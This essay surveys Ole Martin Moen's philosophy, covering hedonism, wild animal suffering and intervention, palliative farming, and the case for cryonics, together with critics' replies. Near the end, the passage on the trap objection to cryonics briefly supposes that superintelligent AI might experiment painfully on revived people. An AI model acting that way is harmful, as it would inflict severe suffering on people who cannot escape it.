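# Ole Martin Moen on hedonism, wild animal suffering, transhumanism and existential risk

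## Moen's career and the argument that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves

Ole Martin Moen is a Norwegian philosopher who works on value theory and applied ethics. According to Moen's CV, the University of Oslo awarded Moen a doctorate in 2013 for a thesis on a hedonistic theory of intrinsic value, advised by Panos Dimas and Roger Crisp. Moen stayed at Oslo as a postdoctoral researcher from 2014 to 2017 and then as a research fellow until 2021, leading a project on what people should not buy and sell. Moen also visited Oxford in 2017, and has held a chair in bioethics at Oslo Metropolitan University (OsloMet) since 2020. Moen's other subjects include sexual ethics, punishment and assisted dying. The most recent journal article on OsloMet's list, written with Einar Duenger Bøhn and published in 2026, is about the biblical prophet Elisha.

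The thesis rests on an old distinction. A thing has intrinsic value if it has value in itself, apart from anything it leads to, and instrumental value if it has value because of what it leads to. Money is the stock case of a merely instrumental good: as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a heap of it would be worthless if nobody ever sold anything. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, begins with prosperity. People want it for the food, drink and clothes it buys, they want those to keep off hunger, thirst and cold, and they want to keep those off so as to stay healthy. The chain has to end in something worth having for its own sake, Moen argues, or nothing in it would get its value from anywhere. (Some philosophers deny that it needs an end. Moen sets them aside.)

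Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only pain intrinsically bad. It is a form of value monism, the view that there is only one kind of intrinsic value. Value pluralists hold that there are several, usually including knowledge, friendship and virtue as well as pleasure. Hedonism is much older than its famous English defenders, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. In *Hedonism before Bentham*, Moen (2015) traces it to early Indian and ancient Greek thought.

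Moen's applied papers contribute to debates that use three more terms. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Human enhancement is the use of biomedical or other technology to improve human capacities beyond treating disease. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's chance of a good future.

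### The two premises

Moen (2016), in *An Argument for Hedonism*, divides the view into two claims that need separate defence:

- P1: Pleasure is intrinsically valuable and pain is intrinsically disvaluable.
- P2: Nothing except pleasure is intrinsically valuable, and nothing except pain is intrinsically disvaluable.

Together, P1 and P2 are equivalent to hedonism, so the whole task is to support them. P1 is easier to support because pluralists normally count pleasure among the things that are valuable in themselves already, whereas they reject P2. Moen defends P1 by answering common objections to it, and P2 by arguing that the other goods pluralists propose have only instrumental value.

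The earlier paper on life and value contains the clearest case for P1. A patient about to undergo surgery can buy an anaesthetic for $5. Without it the operation will be excruciating, but nurses will strap the patient down and the surgeon will wear earplugs, so the result will be equally good, and no psychological damage will follow. The patient still has a reason to pay, and since the two options differ only in pain, the reason must be the pain. In a companion case, a prisoner due to be executed at noon tomorrow can choose between a lethal injection that kills in ten minutes and a crucifixion that takes two days. The prisoner should choose the injection, even though crucifixion gives a longer life.

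Moen adds that people who have felt both happiness and suffering acknowledge, rather than decide, that happiness is better, and that a being like us cannot acknowledge the opposite. Moen concedes that no argument could persuade a creature that truly did not find happiness better than suffering.

One biological objection to P1 is that natural selection gave animals pleasure and pain as signals that steer them towards survival, and that their apparent value is only a product of this function. In the doctoral thesis *Because it feels good*, Moen (2012) answers that explaining what the signals are for does not change the value of the felt experience. That seems right, since a toothache hurts just as much even though it has a function. A determined sceptic will reply that evolution would have made us *believe* that pain is bad whether or not it is. Moen then has to rely on the claim that we experience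 the badness of pain directly.

The surgery case leaves another objection unanswered. Perhaps the patient's reason to pay comes only from *wanting* to avoid the pain, not from the feeling itself. To answer this objection, Moen needs an account of what pleasure and pain are.

### What pleasures have in common

Hedonism also needs such an account to avoid becoming a form of pluralism. If the taste of ice cream, the feeling of being loved and the excitement of a detective story share nothing but the label "pleasure", then a hedonist who values all three seems to value three different things. Many philosophers think they share nothing else. Fred Feldman, for instance, compares the warm drowsiness of sunbathing with the cold jolt of a beer on a hot day, and finds no feeling common to both. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, accepts that pleasures differ this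 much but tries to show that they still form one kind and that we can rank them. "Pleasure" here covers every way of feeling good, and "pain" every way of feeling bad, including grief and boredom.

Two existing theories are meant to explain what such varied pleasures have in common, and Moen rejects both. According to response theory, it is how we react to them. On the strong version of the theory, an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it to continue. Moen's main objection is that this reverses the order of explanation. We want pancakes because they taste good. If their tasting good consisted in our wanting them, "I want pancakes because they are pleasant" would mean only "I want pancakes because I want them". The theory also rules out pleasures we don't desire and pains we don't mind, yet we seem not to mind mild pains. And it merges hedonism with the rival view that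 the good is getting what one wants, though people clearly can enjoy a surprise they had no time to want, or get what they wanted and not enjoy it.

The other theory is Bentham's, which Moen calls split experience theory. It holds that every pleasant or painful episode has two parts, a particular sensation and a separate hedonic level that the sensation causes, just as sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes all move the same thermometer. This would make pleasures and pains easy to compare, but it does not fit experience well. Someone who jams a finger feels the pain in the finger, not a neutral sensation there plus a general drop in mood. If pleasure were separate from the sensation, intense pleasure should pull attention away from whatever one is enjoying, but it does the opposite. Moen also suggests eating a chocolate bar while pinching a finger. Most people will feel a pleasure and a pain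 at once, in different places, which is hard to explain if there is only a single hedonic level.

Moen's own proposal, dimensionalism, treats pleasure and pain as the two ends of a dimension along which experiences vary. Hints of it appear in C. D. Broad, Karl Duncker, Shelly Kagan and John Searle, and Moen takes his central analogy, with loudness, from Kagan. Loudness is a respect in which a symphony, rainfall and birdsong can all differ, rather than a kind of sound or an extra ingredient that accompanies sounds. We can compare how loud they are even though they sound so different. On Moen's view, pleasantness works the same way. All pleasures fall on the positive side of the dimension, which is what unites them, and any two can be ordered because a dimension consists of more and less. The theory also explains why coffee can repel a child and please an adult while apparently tasting the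 same, since the flavour's position on the dimension has changed.

Moen claims only that pleasures and pains lie on this dimension. Searle makes the stronger claim that every experience has a place on it. This raises the question of how an experience at zero would differ from one that is not on the scale at all, and Moen leaves that question open.

Moen's case against strong response theory is good, and it fills the gap in the surgery example. If pain were bad only because we dislike it, we could not explain the dislike by how the pain feels. Moen's view also has independent support. In *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, Labukt (2012) argues that philosophers dismissed the idea of a shared hedonic feel too quickly, since neither introspection nor science clearly counts against it, but grants that most contemporary writers disagree. Moen faults a simpler theory, on which pleasures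 are just experiences that feel good, because its defenders can only tell critics to look again. The same complaint partly applies to dimensionalism. We can *hear* that rain is quieter than an orchestra, but a critic who finds no common scale in sunbathing and beer may still not find one after hearing the analogy.

Ranking pleasures and pains also gives less information than measuring them. We can know that a migraine is worse than a pinprick without knowing how many pinpricks would be as bad as the migraine. Anyone who wants to add up pleasures and pains across a life, or across many lives, has to answer questions like that.

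### Does anything else have value in itself?

P2 says that nothing other than pleasure and pain matters in itself, and Moen cannot prove this by inspecting every candidate. He instead takes the goods that pluralists propose and argues that each matters only because of its effect on pleasure and pain.

Knowledge is a fair test of hedonism. Someone might spend ten years learning how stars form, with no practical use in view. A pluralist says that this understanding is worth having in itself. A hedonist replies that much of its value is the pleasure of working out a hard problem, which is one of the better enjoyments there are. Knowledge in general also helps people avoid harm and get what they need, and since nobody can tell beforehand which piece of it will prove useful, people who are simply curious tend to do better than people who stop to calculate. It therefore makes sense to *treat* knowledge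 as an end even if it isn't one. In the paper on life and value, Moen compares this sort of indirect aim to an archer aiming above the bull's-eye in order to hit it, and to a jogger who runs for health but thinks about getting to the top of the hill, which after enough practice feels like the purpose of the run.

The same account would explain why knowledge *seems* intrinsically good. In a later dissertation, Fanciullo develops this idea into a theory called reliabilist hedonism, which holds that a person's intuitions about what is good track the things that have reliably led that person to enjoyment. Friendship would fit the theory at least as easily as knowledge, because it has brought most people enjoyment since childhood.

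An instrumental explanation does not by itself exclude intrinsic value. Knowledge could bring pleasure and also be good in its own right. The hedonist therefore needs a principle of economy, on which we have no grounds for crediting a good with further value once its effects account for everything we want to say about it. In response, the pluralist should look for value that the effects don't explain. For example, a dying scholar might ask whether their life's work was correct, when the true answer is no and will bring only grief. Many people would think there is still some reason to tell the truth, while the hedonist would see none unless the truth does somebody some good.

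In *An Argument for Intrinsic Value Monism* (2016), Moen gives another argument against pluralism, one that doesn't rely on pleasure. Pluralists point out that values seem very different from one another, that some resist comparison, and that a person can reasonably regret giving up a smaller good for a greater one. Moen answers that monism is compatible with all of this. His positive argument, which the thesis calls the nominal-notable argument, concerns comparisons between a trace of one value and a large amount of another, such as a barely interesting fact and a lifelong friendship. We make such comparisons easily. A monist can explain this ease by saying that both sides contain different amounts of the same thing, while a pluralist has to say what the friendship has more of. Pluralists can reply that good judgement can weigh two things without reducing them to a common value, so the strength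 of Moen's argument depends on how well that reply can be answered.

If monism is true, P2 follows easily from P1, since pleasure is an intrinsic value and there is only one. Without P1, monism doesn't establish what that value is. *Monotheism and Value Monism* (Jakobsen 2024) discusses the monism of the theologian and philosopher Robert Adams, and a theist of that kind has a quite different candidate. The philosopher Christian Blum names Moen as one of only a few contemporary defenders of monism, a view that predominated through most of the history of philosophy.

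### The experience machine and cruel pleasures

The best-known counterexample to P2 is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that could stimulate the brain to produce any experiences a person would like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person floats in a tank the whole time and, once inside, believes that it is all really happening. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, and that we would be right, because we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble lists this as one of the three main objections that explain why hedonism has so few advocates now.

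Moen maintains in the thesis that hedonism withstands the experience machine objection, and the treatment of knowledge suggests a defence. In ordinary life, illusions break down, and people who lose touch with their surroundings come to harm. A strong dislike of living in an illusion is therefore useful to creatures that seek pleasure, and it would persist even in a thought experiment where the illusion is safe.

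That is a respectable explanation of the reluctance, but it creates a difficulty for Moen, because his surgery case also works by stipulation. He removes every consequence except pain, asks whether we still care, and treats the answer as evidence. Nozick likewise removes every difference in pleasure and asks whether we still care about reality. A hedonist who trusts our judgement about the patient but not about the machine has to say why. The best candidate for a reason is Moen's remark that we acknowledge the goodness of happiness and cannot do otherwise, since people disagree about the machine while hardly anyone is neutral about agony. However, the remark supports P1 much better than P2, because someone who has thought hard about the machine and still refuses it will say that they, too, are acknowledging something.

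Cruelty presents the opposite problem for hedonism. A torturer enjoys the victim's screams, and most people feel that the enjoyment makes the scene worse. Broad, on whose account of hedonic tone Moen draws, pressed this objection. Moen remarks in passing, while discussing Ayn Rand's ethics, that a hedonist cannot divide pleasures into valuable and disvaluable ones, since the standard used to divide them would then be the ultimate value. This implies that the torturer's pleasure is good in itself, and that the scene is terrible because of the victim's pain and whatever a taste for cruelty leads the torturer to do next.

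Stuart Rachels (1998) defends the same conclusion at greater length, arguing that all pleasant experiences are good in some way, even when the pleasure is undeserved or taken in something bad. This is easier to accept than it sounds when there is a real victim, because the suffering will usually be far greater than the pleasure. P1 and P2 also concern only what is good and bad, so whether a large enough crowd of spectators could justify a torture depends on a further principle about right action. The conclusion is less comfortable when there is no victim, as when someone privately enjoys imagining the agony of others and it never affects how that person behaves. A hedonist cannot object to this pleasure, and will have to say that our distaste for it is a sound habit applied where it has no purpose.

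### Whose pain counts, and what life is worth

Neither premise is limited to human beings. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is bad in any creature that can feel it, and intelligence and species matter only so far as they change what the creature feels. *The Ethics of Wild Animal Suffering* (Moen, 2016) applies this impartial view to wild animals.

Moen argues for tying value to feeling in his reply to Rand, the Russian-American novelist who held that an agent's own life is its ultimate value. Rand imagined an immortal, indestructible robot and said that it could value nothing because it had nothing to lose. Moen replies with two robots. One can break, and can act to avoid breaking, but feels nothing. Its actions only move stuff from place to place, and none of this matters to the robot. The other can never cease to exist but has the full range of human emotions. It will be miserable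 if its house burns down, so it has a reason not to burn it down. The risk of death is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for value, and the capacity to feel seems to be what counts.

In the paper, though, Moen works within Rand's framework, in which every value is a value *for* some agent. He shows that my pain is bad for me, but an egoist can accept this and still ask why my pain should matter to anyone else. To establish duties towards strangers or animals, Moen needs the less personal notion of intrinsic value in the 2016 argument, on which pain is simply bad, and a principle that gives other people a reason to do something about it.

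Moen holds that it is rational to choose to go on living if and only if one has reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness. One of his examples is a patient with two years left who can buy a medicine that costs three quarters of a salary, causes constant nausea and adds two or three months. If the poverty and the nausea are bad enough, the patient should turn the medicine down and enjoy the two years. Rand had made morality depend on a prior choice to live, so critics asked whether someone who chose otherwise would escape morality. Moen thinks hedonism does better on this point, since even a terrorist who hates life can tell happiness from suffering and cannot give up that ability by an act of will.

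A hedonist still has good reason to abhor death, because only the living can feel pleasure. Moen keeps a version of Rand's slogan by separating the *purpose* of living, which is happiness, from the *standard* for deciding what to do, which may well be life. Happiness tends to come from pursuing other things, and a person who aims at living well is likelier to get it than one who chases pleasant feelings. Dietz (2021) builds an objection to hedonism on the same observation. If the happiest people are those who care about their children or their work for its own sake, then on Moen's theory they are wrong about what has value in itself. Moen can accept this, because people can gain happiness from a pursuit even if they are wrong about why it is valuable. His theory does imply, however, that a life with no experience left in it, such as that of a body kept alive after consciousness has permanently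 ended, has no value for the person whose life it is.

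## The suffering of wild animals and the case for intervening

Wild animal suffering is the pain and distress of animals living in nature, from causes such as hunger, disease, parasites and predation. If pain is bad in any creature that can feel it, much of what is bad in the world happens unseen in nature. In *The Ethics of Wild Animal Suffering*, Moen complains that almost all animal ethicists have ignored the subject and written about captive animals instead. Anthropocentrism ordinarily means counting only human suffering, and Moen suggests that counting only the suffering humans *cause* is a "second anthropocentrism". If the victim's species makes no moral difference, it is unclear why the culprit's should. In 2017, the year after the paper came out, Moen discussed the subject with the philosopher Morten Tønnessen at På Kanten, a Norwegian philosophy festival. OsloMet records only the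 title of the conversation.

Moen writes for readers who already care about animals. They need not be hedonists, as long as they think that suffering matters a good deal. The argument runs:

1. Mammals and birds can suffer, and wild ones can suffer as much as captive ones.
2. Wild mammals and birds far outnumber captive ones, and many of them, perhaps most, suffer at least as much.
3. Suffering is bad whatever its cause, and people have some reason to help prevent what is bad.
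4. People sometimes have a duty to help humans whose suffering has a natural cause. Species as such makes no moral difference, so they sometimes have a duty to help animals too.
5. There are things people can do about wild animal suffering, now or in the future.
6. Therefore people have a reason, and sometimes a duty, to reduce wild animal suffering, and should look for ways to do it.

The reason in the conclusion is what philosophers call *pro tanto*: it counts for something, but other considerations can outweigh it.

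To support premise 1, Moen points out that sparrows, rabbits and bears have the same kind of neurons and the same pain fibres as humans, react to injury as we do, and stop reacting under anaesthetic. For premise 2, he uses a United Nations figure of about 25 billion livestock alive at any one time, and estimates by the writer Brian Tomasik of 60 to 200 billion wild birds and 100 to 1,000 billion wild mammals. The middle of those ranges gives roughly 700 billion wild animals, more than 25 times the number of livestock. The ratio could be as low as 6 or as high as 48, but wild animals are the large majority either way. Moen leaves out fish, amphibians, reptiles and invertebrates because their ability to suffer is more open to dispute, though his conclusion is stronger if they can suffer.

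### Why most young animals die early

Much of the case for premise 2 comes from population biology. Some species, such as humans, have few offspring and take great care of each one, which biologists call K-selection. Others have dozens, hundreds or even millions of offspring and do little for any of them, which is called r-selection. Most species fall between the two.

Suppose a pair of frogs lays 2,000 eggs a year for five years, or 10,000 in all. If the population stays the same size, on average two of the 10,000 survive to replace their parents, and the other 9,998 die before they can breed. Moen uses a less extreme example, in which the average female has 50 young a year. If she breeds for only one year, 48 of the 50, or 96%, die early.

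This arithmetic shows how many animals die young but doesn't measure what their deaths feel like. Many frog eggs die before they can feel anything. To infer suffering from early death, Moen assumes that animals become conscious shortly after birth, that starving or being killed by a predator often hurts, and that such short lives contain little pleasure to make up for it.

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, dispute each of those steps. They are responding to Tomasik, the philosopher Oscar Horta and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, but their criticism also applies to Moen. Predators usually kill very young animals quickly. Newborns of r-selected species may be only dimly conscious, since a capacity for suffering takes resources and is of little use to an animal that will probably die by bad luck whatever it does. Even a short life can include food, warmth and exploration.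 Fear may also dull the pain of an attack, as it does in rats exposed to cats.

Browning and Veit add that counting bad lives is not the same as measuring suffering, and illustrate this with Horta's example of Atlantic cod. A pair produces two million eggs, and two of the young reach adulthood. If one egg in ten hatches, each hatchling is a tenth as sentient as an adult, and each suffers intensely for ten seconds before dying, the total is equivalent to 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, of intense adult suffering. The two survivors live 16 years each, or 11,680 days in total. If their lives are barely good, at 0.1 on a scale where intense suffering counts as 100, their pleasure is equivalent to 11.7 days at that intensity, five times the suffering. (Browning and Veit put it at more than eight times, but their figures give five.) The result reverses if each hatchling suffers for a minute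 instead of ten seconds, because the suffering then comes to 13.9 days.

Theory also does not settle whether suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 1995 Ng published a model in which it had to, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found a mathematical error in the model, and the corrected version allows either result. Moen never relied on the model. A February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, warns against relying on this type of reasoning.

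Browning and Veit accept that wild animals suffer a great deal, which is all Moen needs for a reason to help. But they question whether the world would be better with fewer wild animals, and that matters for his boldest proposal.

### Is it any of our business?

Moen rejects the common reply that suffering in the wild is natural and so not bad. He answers that cancer is natural too. If a rock hits your head and the pain lasts two days, the pain is just as bad whether a man threw the rock or an avalanche carried it.

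A more careful version of the objection holds that nature itself has value and that we should leave it as it is. Moen replies that Earth has changed radically over 3.5 billion years, so it would be curious if it had just now reached the state we ought to preserve for ever. And if the value lies in the existence of nature and its many species, people can reduce suffering without losing it. But some conservationists, according to Sandler and Palmer's (2025) review of the debate, *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, value the spontaneity of ecological processes. They would lose something in a fully managed nature even if every species survived. Moen can reject that value because he thinks only pleasure and pain have intrinsic value, but readers who merely grant that suffering matters a good deal will have to weigh it.

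A lion does no wrong when it kills a gazelle, and Moen agrees that justice and duty do not apply among animals. But they do not apply among toddlers either, and we still care when things go badly for a toddler. The case for intervening therefore does not depend on predators doing wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Jeff McMahan had argued that we have a reason to stop a predator when we easily can. Moen thinks they overlook how much more suffering comes from disease, parasites, cold and hunger, which tend to kill slowly, than from predation.

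Others say that animals have a claim to be left alone. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan called wild animals "other nations" that should carve out their own destiny. Moen objects that a tiger is as much an outsider to a gazelle as a human is, and asks why Regan assumes gazelles are "radical libertarians". Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka have since developed the idea into a theory that wild animals form sovereign communities. Moen's objection still counts against this theory, because a gazelle gains little from belonging to a sovereign community that includes the tiger.

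One possible objection to intervening is that we must not harm wild animals but have no duty to rescue them. Moen tests this by adapting Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom you can save at little cost. He replaces the child with a puppy that fell in by accident, and it still seems that you should wade in. But humans bred dogs to depend on them, and several philosophers, including Palmer, think we owe help to domestic animals because of that relationship and do not owe it to wild animals in general. Sandler and Palmer's example of a tortoise stuck on its back is a better test. Most people would probably turn it over, which supports Moen's view, but a duty to help an animal you happen to meet is much narrower than a duty to manage ecosystems.

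### What Moen would have people do

For now, Moen recommends feeding and sheltering individual animals, giving them basic veterinary care, and euthanising those that are very ill. He answers the objection that this is futile by saying that nobody thinks Oskar Schindler wasted his time because millions of others died in the camps. He does not discuss a difficulty that follows from his own population argument. Where food limits a population, feeding adults, unlike euthanising dying animals, may lead to more young and so to more early deaths.

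Moen also wants an end to rewilding, including the reintroduction of wolves, beavers and lynx. This is the paper's least cautious and least well supported recommendation. When McMahan suggests using genetic engineering to turn carnivores into herbivores, Moen worries that prey would multiply and then live badly. By the same reasoning, bringing back wolves might leave fewer deer to starve, and Moen does not estimate whether this would outweigh the suffering the wolves cause.

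Moen's main aim is to encourage research. He thinks only future technology could reduce wild animal suffering on a large scale, so he wants its developers to keep the problem in mind and to avoid spreading unregulated wildlife to other planets. He dismisses an imaginary scheme to bomb forests with aspirin as sure to backfire. He also considers the philosopher David Pearce's plan to re-engineer animals' nervous systems so that they feel only degrees of bliss, but finds it remote and needlessly complicated.

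Moen considers the Noah's Ark Suggestion the least problematic large-scale strategy. It would drastically reduce the number of sentient animals in the wild and keep members of every species in large wildlife parks that spare them the worst suffering. He does not argue that anyone should carry it out, but uses it to show that we cannot assume nothing will ever be possible to do about wild animal suffering.

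An obvious objection is that intervening in this way would kill billions of animals, many with good lives. Moen imagines a burning barn with 20 cows. If you do nothing, ten escape and ten burn to death. If you release a gas, all 20 die instantly. If burning is a tragedy for a cow and painless death is not, there is a strong reason to use the gas. Alternatively, people could sterilise wild animals and let the populations die out, since never coming into existence presumably harms nobody.

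Neither reply fits easily with hedonism. On Moen's theory, a painless death deprives an animal of whatever pleasure it had ahead of it, and a world with fewer happy animals contains less pleasure, the only thing that is good in itself, even if nobody is there to miss it. The suggestion is therefore justified only if most of the lives it prevents would be bad, and Browning and Veit have shown how uncertain that is.

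Moen expects the animals in the parks to live almost as they would have done otherwise, but does not explain what the wolves would eat. Sandler and Palmer think that any system built to maximise wild animal welfare would resemble a large zoo with limited contact between species. They also point out that the general line of thought seems to imply that, if wild lives are bad and we cannot improve them, the huge loss of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years is good news. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen shares Moen's concern but opposes large-scale ecological destruction, according to Mullineaux's (2023) review of his book *Wild Animal Ethics*. He would rather use gene editing to change how animals eat and reproduce.

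### Would intervention do more harm than good?

In 1973 Singer wrote that, judging by our record, interfering with wildlife would probably increase suffering. Moen says the record is unfair evidence, since people have almost never *tried* to avoid harming animals. That is true, but good intentions don't make it possible to predict what will happen to an ecosystem. Moen's other reply is more persuasive. He compares us to a peasant who lives beside a concentration camp and can do nothing to stop it, but who should still acknowledge what goes on there, keep looking for ways to help, and be ready to take in anyone who escapes.

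Delon and Purves (2018) strengthen Singer's worry in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*. They accept the *pro tanto* duty but argue that ecosystems are so complex that we have no grounds to expect an intervention to reduce suffering rather than add to it.

Small interventions now look more promising than this suggests. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* reports that vaccinating wild populations against rabies has worked with only mild ecological disruption, though uncertainty remains the strongest objection to large interventions. *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* (2024) collects evidence that lower birth rates raise survival, especially among the young, and improve body condition in horses, rabbits and white-tailed deer. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog discusses the objection that a sterilised population will soon recover because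 the remaining animals have more food. The author replies that recovery may take several years, which would spare many animals in the meantime. Contraception might therefore reduce wild animal numbers while improving the lives of those that remain. This is a gentler aim than phasing wild animals out, but someone would have to keep administering the contraceptives.

The most recent philosophical work also favours small steps. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) argues for precautionary intervention that takes ecological uncertainty seriously. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, argues that wildlife managers can try to reduce natural suffering while pursuing conservation. Sandler and Palmer are more doubtful, because even a vaccine may help one species but harm its prey or competitors. They also report that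 advocates of redesigning whole ecosystems accept that nobody could do it responsibly today. The Noah's Ark Suggestion therefore remains about as hypothetical as it was in 2016.

### Palliative farming

There is less of this uncertainty on farms, because people already control what the animals eat. In *Palliative Farming* (2022), Moen and the Oxford philosopher Katrien Devolder ask whether farmers could relieve suffering with drugs. They start from palliative medicine, in which doctors give dying patients increasing doses of painkillers and do not worry much about dependence, since the patients will not live long enough to go through withdrawal. Many factory-farmed animals are in a similar position. A broiler chicken, bred for meat, typically lives less than six weeks, and may grow so fast that its legs cannot carry it. Moen and Devolder also describe broilers as constantly hungry and say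 that many suffer broken legs at slaughter. This fits poorly with Moen's 2016 suggestion that a typical life in the wild may be worse than one in captivity, partly because captive animals have enough food and die quickly.

The drugs would be opiates, benzodiazepines (which reduce anxiety) and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. All three cost between one and seven US cents per human dose, and farmers could mix them into feed. In one experiment, chickens offered both plain feed and feed containing a painkiller learned to eat an amount of the drug that suited their condition.

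Moen and Devolder reply to many objections. They argue that if deciding what is good for animals is paternalistic, then so are laws against cramped cages. They concede that drugging a cow until she no longer cares about losing her calf may well violate her nature, but reply that farmers could vary the drug and the dose, or use it only before slaughter. Defenders of animal rights will object that doctors turn to palliative care when nothing else can help, whereas people could simply stop factory farming. Moen and Devolder answer that even if running a factory farm is wrong, it may still be right to press farmers to make it less painful for the animals. They compare this to requiring farmers to use anaesthetic when they castrate piglets.

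A harder objection is that the drugs might prolong factory farming by easing consumers' consciences. Moen and Devolder doubt that people who avoid meat for the animals' sake would start eating more of it, and they expect the industry's future to depend on cheap, tasty substitutes. Yet when they discuss drug residues in meat, they cite evidence that many people prefer pork from pigs that received pain relief. If pain relief makes pork easier to sell, it could also slow the move to substitutes. They consider drug theft and environmental damage the most serious concerns, and accept that these might rule the idea out. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether palliative farming is feasible, and that the number of animals involved makes it worth finding out.

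## Cryonics, longer lives and the enhancement of human beings

For a hedonist like Moen, death is bad because it deprives people of future pleasure, and cryonics is an attempt to avoid that loss. When medicine can no longer keep a person alive, a cryonics organisation cools the body or brain to a very low temperature, in the hope that future doctors can revive and cure the patient. The American physics instructor Robert Ettinger proposed the idea in 1964. By 2023, about 5,500 people worldwide were in storage or had signed up, according to BMJ's *Grieving those frozen between life and death* (2023).

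*The Case for Cryonics* (Moen, 2015) argues that there is a small but non-negligible chance that revival is technically possible, and that even a small chance can make cryonics a rational choice, since burial and cremation offer none.

### Could revival work?

Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, describe the usual cryonics procedure. After a doctor declares the patient legally dead, the team restores circulation as far as it can, gives anti-clotting drugs, and cools the body in ice water to below 10°C. It then pumps in a solution that makes tissue turn glassy instead of filling with ice crystals, a process called vitrification. Finally, the team stores the body in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where almost nothing changes for centuries.

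Researchers can test in the laboratory whether cold stops chemical change and whether vitrification limits ice damage, and neither claim is very controversial. It is much harder to test whether a legally dead brain is still recoverable, or whether future medicine could undo the damage from dying and from preservation itself.

Moen bases his case on what we know about death, on cryobiology (the study of living things at low temperatures) and on what we can expect of nanorobots, machines small enough to repair cells. What counts as "irreversible" death has changed over time. Doctors once could not revive a patient whose heart had stopped, but they later learned how. Supporters of cryonics therefore often use a stricter test, under which a person is dead only when nobody could, even in principle, recover the information in the brain that made them who they were.

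Some biological evidence suggests that cryonics could work. Clinics routinely freeze and thaw sperm, eggs and tissue. Minerva and Sandberg also cite frozen cat brains that showed electrical activity after thawing, and nematode worms that kept long-term memories after revival. They add that nobody knows whether enough survives in a human brain to preserve a person's identity.

Repair is the weakest part of the case. Symons, in *The Ice Age cometh*, quotes Moen as saying that revival needs only "further refinement and convergence of technologies that already exist". Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, replies that restoring a frozen embryo is very different from restoring a frozen brain, which may take machines that assemble matter molecule by molecule. Scientists dispute whether the laws of nature allow such machines. "Refinement" understates the difficulty, although Moen's first claim requires only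 that the chance of revival is not negligible.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) have since surveyed 312 neuroscientists in *What are memories made of?*. They asked about a laboratory animal's brain that had been fixed with aldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place, and then cooled, assuming that everything went perfectly. The median estimate of the chance that such a brain would still hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with few near the middle, so the median hides a split in the field.

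The same team asked 334 American doctors a question closer to cryonics in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). The doctors were asked to imagine an elderly patient whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose brain structure was intact down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough memory and personality for revival to be possible one day. When asked simply how plausible revival was, 47% called it implausible and 28% plausible.

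These surveys are evidence against the claim that cryonics is absurd, but they are weak evidence for any particular probability that it would work. Fewer than 8% of the neuroscientists invited took part, and Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preservation. Both surveys also assumed near-perfect preservation, which real patients seldom get.

Revival might also mean running a copy of the brain on a computer. The median neuroscientist expected this to be feasible for humans around 2125. *Biostasis* (2024), a research roadmap for preservation and revival, describes a dispute over whether reproducing the brain's computations would be enough for a copy to have experiences, or whether the copy would need the same physical interactions between its parts. The answer matters a great deal for Moen, since a perfect copy that felt nothing would be worth no more than the unfeeling robot in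 his reply to Rand.

### Is there nothing to lose?

The chance of revival is the doctors' estimate multiplied by the chances of everything else that must go right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance of preservation as good as the survey described, a 40% chance that the organisation keeps the body cold for long enough, a 50% chance that someone develops the means of revival, and a 50% chance that someone then uses it on this patient. If we take the doctors' figure as 25%, the chance of revival is 1%. If each of the four invented figures were half as large, it would be about 0.06%.

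Ettinger thought cryonics was worth trying even if the chance of success was small. He reasoned that people who are frozen might gain a long life, and that if they were never revived, they would be no worse off than if they had been buried. Story calls this the standard argument and lists Moen among the writers who come close to it.

The table tests this for a person with a 1% chance of revival. One unit is the value of one good year, and all the figures are invented. Story puts the price at $80,000 or more, and the cost in the table is the value of what that money could otherwise have bought.

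| Outcome | Chance | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revival | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Revival to a good life | 0.9% | +100 | +0.9 |
| Revival to a bad life | 0.1% | −100 | −0.1 |
| Cost of signing up | certain | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | +0.3 |

On these figures cryonics is worth buying, but the buyer certainly loses the money and might wake to a life worse than death. At a 0.06% chance of revival, the total is about −0.45 because the cost far outweighs everything else. A dying person with money and nobody to leave it to could ignore the cost, but most people can't.

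Story's trap objection concerns the row for a bad life. A person is in a trap if their life has permanently stopped being worth living and they cannot end it. Revived people might fall into one because they have so little control over who wakes them and why. Future humans or superintelligent AI might experiment on them painfully to learn about the past. Or a company might upload a customer's mind to a virtual world that residents cannot leave and that runs at 10,000 times normal speed, so that 50 years of operation would feel like 500,000 years of tedium.

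According to Story, Moen's paper, like Ettinger's book, answers the worry about an unbearable future by saying that a revived person could always commit suicide. That answers many versions of the worry, but not traps, in which suicide is by definition impossible. Story adds that some miserable people would be unwilling to end their lives even if they could.

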